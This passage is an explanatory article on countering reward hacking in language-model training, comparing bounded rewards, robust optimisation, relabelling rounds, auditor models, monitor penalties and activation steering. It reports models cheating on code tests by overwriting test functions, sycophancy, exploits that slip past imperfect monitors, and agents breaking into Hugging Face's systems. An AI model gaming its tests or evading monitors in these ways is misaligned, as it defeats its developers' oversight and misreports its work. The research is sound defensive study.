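reward = σ(r − r_ref)

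where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The result is the reward model's own estimate of the probability that the new answer beats the reference answer. It changes fastest when the two are about equally good and flattens out as the new answer pulls ahead. With several reference answers, the method averages the results, but one was enough in the experiments.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the model before reward training, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, another language model.

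| Reward | After one pass through the data | At the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Weight-averaged reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The researchers chose each method's best checkpoint using separate test prompts, so the last method's final checkpoint could outperform the one chosen as best. Preference As Reward kept the policy from collapsing after its peak but did not improve the peak itself. It also remained stable through a second pass over the data, unlike the other two modified rewards.

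A win rate of 0.1% looks more like a general breakdown than overuse of some phrase. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards, and Fu and colleagues found that unbounded rewards made the critic's training unstable. When they used GRPO, which has no critic, they saw no reward hacking in the same setting. Bounding rewards may therefore help as much by stabilizing the critic's training as by any effect on shortcuts.

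The effect on a phrase such as "rather than" depends on how good the answer already is. With β = 0.1, the HelpSteer2 bonus would multiply the odds of the phrase by 23 under the unmodified score. Under the modified score, it would multiply them by 2.2 for an answer that ties with the reference and by 1.1 for an answer that leads by three points. Most of the drop from 23 to 2.2 is only a change of scale, since the slope of σ is never more than a quarter and a β four times as large would do the same. The further drop to 1.1 is a real change, because an answer that is already good gains almost nothing from adding the phrase.

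Preference As Reward helps the guitar policy less. When the reward is the classifier's log-odds, training with β = 0.1 puts a negation in nearly every output. Preference As Reward, with a reference sentence that has no negation, lowers the share to 79%, but true success is still only 35%. Bounding the reward limits how much a negation can add to it, but negated sentences still score highest.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

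Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treat the proxy as one piece of evidence about the true reward. They assume that the two have a correlation of ρ on the reference policy's behaviour. They then look for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function with that correlation. Let s be the proxy reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The policy should then maximise

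ρ E_π[s] − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ²(π ‖ π_ref) − E_π[s]²)

For a single prompt, χ² is the sum of π(y)² / π_ref(y) over all outputs, minus 1. Like the KL divergence, it measures how far the policy has moved, but it grows much faster when a rare output becomes common. The first term of the bound increases with the proxy score, and the second lowers the bound for any shift in the policy beyond what the proxy's scores account for. If the assumption holds, the true reward improves on the reference policy's by at least this bound, in units of the true reward's standard deviation.

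In the original guitar example the assumption fails. Negated sentences score higher but are less often correct, so the correlation is −0.11. Suppose instead that the classifier gives 0.78 to real contradictions without a negation and 0.38 to the other sentences without one. Their average is still 0.60, but the correlation is now 0.87. The optimal policies are as follows:

| Objective | Outputs with a negation | True success |
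|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 5% | 54% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 34% | 75% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | nearly 100% | 30% |
| Worst case, any assumed ρ above 0 and up to 0.98 | 12% | 92% |

The worst-case objective does better here because it reweights outputs in proportion to their scores, while the KL optimum reweights them exponentially. Under the worst-case objective, negated sentences still become 2.4 times as common, but real contradictions without a negation also become 1.7 times as common rather than being displaced. The low-scoring sentences disappear.

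Liu, Sun and Zheng tested the method on five tasks, only one of which involved training a language model. The others were simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood-sugar control and watering tomatoes. Their policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with an earlier method from *Correlated Proxies* and were competitive on the true reward. A developer has to guess ρ and estimate how much more often the policy takes each action than the reference policy did. The researchers found that a poorly trained estimator let policies reach situations the reference policy never encountered, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

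### Stopping early and collecting new labels

In Fu and colleagues' experiment, all the methods reached about the same peak, so stopping ordinary training at the right moment would have worked nearly as well as reshaping the reward. Finding that moment requires judgements that don't come from the reward model. For example, judging 170 outputs from each of ten checkpoints takes 1,700 judgements. A method that keeps the policy near its peak for longer makes the timing less important.

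Early stopping does not remove habits that the policy has picked up. True reward can keep rising while a phrase spreads, as long as other improvements outweigh the harm. In the original guitar example, true success falls from the first step, so the best checkpoint is the reference policy.

A more thorough remedy is to have people label the trained policy's outputs, retrain the reward model on those labels, and train the policy again. Among 1,000 outputs of the guitar policy trained with β = 0.1, about 640 would contain a negation, and about 450 of those would not be contradictions. There are about 17 such cases in 1,000 examples from MultiNLI.

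Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this process, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of human raters to provide the "gold" score. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 million or 160 million. After one round, optimizing the policy too far drove its gold score below zero. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even when the policy moved far from its starting point. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

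Two choices mattered a great deal. The first was to train each new reward model on the labels from every round so far, which worked better than using only the latest labels. The guitar example suggests why. Suppose the retrained classifier learns only that 30% of negated sentences and 55% of the others are contradictions, and uses those figures as scores. A policy trained on it from the original starting point would write a negation in 0.4% of its outputs. The next round of labeled sentences would then contain almost no negations, and a classifier trained on that round alone could learn the old shortcut again.

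The second choice was to restart the policy from its original version in each round. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. Policies that started partway between the previous round's initial and trained policies improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but did not perform as well as those that restarted fully.

New labels also can't correct a preference that the raters share. Pang and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback can amplify one-sided political views, which may come from who the raters are. A mild preference for "rather than" would likewise survive every round.

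### Comparing outputs with human text

Pang and colleagues also suggest training a discriminator, a classifier that separates the policy's outputs from human-written text, and rewarding the policy for outputs the discriminator can't distinguish from human writing, but they did not test this. *ARAML* (2019) is an early text generator built on a similar idea. It gives more weight to samples the discriminator scores highly, and it explores only near real training examples to keep learning stable.

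One change is to add a discriminator's log-odds that a text is human to the policy's reward. If the discriminator is perfect and sees equal numbers of human and generated texts, these log-odds equal log h(y) − log π(y), where h is the distribution of human text and π is the policy. Their average over the policy's texts is −KL(π ‖ h), so the added reward is equivalent to a KL penalty that pulls the policy towards human writing instead of the reference policy. This would help with habits inherited from earlier models' text, which the ordinary KL penalty does not restrain.

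Suppose 5% of comparable human texts contain a negation, while 64% of the policy's outputs do. Using this cue alone, the discriminator would give a negated output a 7% chance of being human. As the policy's rate fell towards 5%, that probability would rise to 50% and the pressure to use fewer negations would disappear, so the discriminator would discourage overuse without eliminating negation. But it could not detect whether a particular negation was needed, and it would also penalise answers for being better than human ones. Pang and colleagues warn that text generators are hard to train this way.

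### One model finds exploits, another flags them

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, from February 2026, trains two models against a fixed reward model. The Hacker is a text generator that earns reward for high scores and for escaping detection. The Auditor is a small network that takes the reward model's internal activity as input and estimates the probability A that an answer's high score is deserved.

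The Auditor learns from good answers in the original preference data and from suspicious answers by the Hacker. An answer is suspicious if it outscores the preferred answer and its internal representation differs from the rejected answer's in a different direction than the preferred answer's does. Once the Auditor is ready, a new policy trains on

reward = r × A^γ

where γ sets how severely a low A reduces the reward. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

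| Measure | Before reward training | Ordinary reward training | With a KL penalty | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
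| Problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor prevented most of the hacking and preserved nearly all of the helpfulness. It also worked to some extent against exploits it wasn't trained on. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut average response length from 347 tokens to 178, though it was much less effective against cheating on code.

On test answers that all had high proxy rewards, the Auditor's average estimate was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With those values and γ = 2, the reward would fall from 0.95 to 0.75 for "Nobody is on the stage" and from 0.95 to 0.04 for "Nobody is singing". A typical sentence without a negation would get 0.48, so real contradictions with "nobody" would still score higher. This works only if the proxy rewards are positive, because multiplying a reward of −2 by a number between 0 and 1 raises it.

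The method can only use distinctions that the reward model represents internally. If a classifier never compares "nobody" with the premise, its internal activity may be much the same for both sentences. The paper also acknowledges that flaws in the preference data may need other remedies. Those flaws probably include raters' preference for "not X, but Y", since the Auditor would treat an answer containing a phrase that raters favour as a preferred answer.

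### Penalising flagged outputs or leaving them out

A developer with a monitor that flags exploits can penalize the flagged outputs by subtracting reward, or screen them out of the update. A 2025 benchmark compared the two on programming problems. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, could earn full reward by solving the problem or by overwriting the function that tested its code. Without a safeguard, it ended up cheating 79% of the time. With a perfect monitor, penalties brought this down to about 0% and screening to 0.9%. Screening left in answers that both solved the problem and overwrote the function, and overwriting slowly became more common.

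With less accurate monitors, screening did less harm to programming ability, but cheating broke out in more of the runs. Penalties could also fail if they were too small. In one run the monitor was 90% accurate. An exploit earned 0.5 if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if not, an average of 0.8, while an honest wrong answer earned 0.5. Cheating still paid. To prevent this, the penalty has to exceed

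(reward for an exploit − reward for the honest alternative) / share of exploits caught

which here is (3.5 − 0.5) / 0.9, or 3.3. The run used a penalty of 3.

### Setting a penalty for the guitar policy

A fixed penalty on every negation hits correct and incorrect ones alike. In the original guitar example with β = 0.1, it has these effects:

| Penalty | Outputs with a negation | Real contradictions with a negation | True success |
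|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 19% | 39% |
| 0.20 | 19% | 6% | 50% |
| 0.35 | 5% | 1.5% | 54% |
| 0.80 | 0.06% | 0.02% | 55% |

A penalty of 0.35 for negation cancels the average reward gap and returns negation to its original frequency. A larger penalty raises true success by at most one more point and eliminates nearly all real contradictions that contain a negation.

A better penalty applies only when a separate checker judges that a negated sentence is not a contradiction. Suppose the checker flags 80% of false contradictions and 10% of real ones, and the policy cannot predict the checker's errors. With a penalty of P, the average reward is 0.95 − 0.8P for a false contradiction with a negation and 0.95 − 0.1P for a real one, compared with 0.60 for other sentences. False contradictions get less reward than other sentences, and real ones get more, only if P is between 0.44 and 3.5.

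Within that range, a P near 0.6 is sensible. Real contradictions with a negation then receive a reward of 0.89 and false ones 0.47, and their average is almost exactly 0.60. A policy that can't yet distinguish them gains no reward by using "nobody" more or less often, so the word remains available while the policy learns. A policy that can distinguish them would reach a true success rate of about 65%, with a negation in 23% of its outputs, nearly all of them correct. A much larger P would discourage negation before the policy had learned when to use it.

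### Steering the model after training

A developer can also suppress reward hacking while the finished model is running, by changing its internal activity. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, tested this in October 2026 on Qwen3.5-27B, using programming tasks with deliberately broken tests that the model could pass only by cheating. They compared the model's activity when it decided to cheat with its activity when it declined, and took the difference as a direction v of length 1. At each step of the model's reasoning, they replaced the activity h with

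h − max(0, v · h − τ) v

This leaves the activity alone unless it goes further than τ in the cheating direction, in which case it trims the excess.

The model originally cheated on 27% of the broken tasks and solved 75% of the intact ones. Capping its activity in this way cut cheating to 3% or less, with no significant loss of ability. A variant that added a specially trained vector at every step cut it to 0%. Written instructions against reward hacking cut it to 2%, though the researchers expect instructions to become less reliable in long sessions. Steering also reduced hacking on tasks in ordinary language after the researchers adjusted the settings, but they tested only one model.

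For a verbal habit, the comparison would have to be between needed and unneeded corrections, because suppressing negation in general could make the model worse at denying anything.

### Are there too many exploits to patch?

Sceptics regard all these measures as patches. In their view, a policy that exploits its reward has found the behaviour that earns the most reward. Developers cannot anticipate every exploit, and more capable policies will find more of them. The policy can also test millions of outputs on the reward model, while the reward model learns what people want from a limited supply of labels.

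With repeated labelling, people label what the current policy writes, so nobody has to anticipate the exploits, and the effort goes to those the policy has actually found. Pang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that this approach had been successful so far, provided that developers could afford enough good labels and enough rounds. It also helped a great deal in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, although some exploitation remained after every round.

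The harm from that remainder depends on what the policy can do between rounds. A chatbot that overuses "rather than" for a few months does little harm. Meek and colleagues point to a much more serious case, in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, largely because of badly configured training environments. Collecting new labels after such an incident would be too late to prevent the harm.
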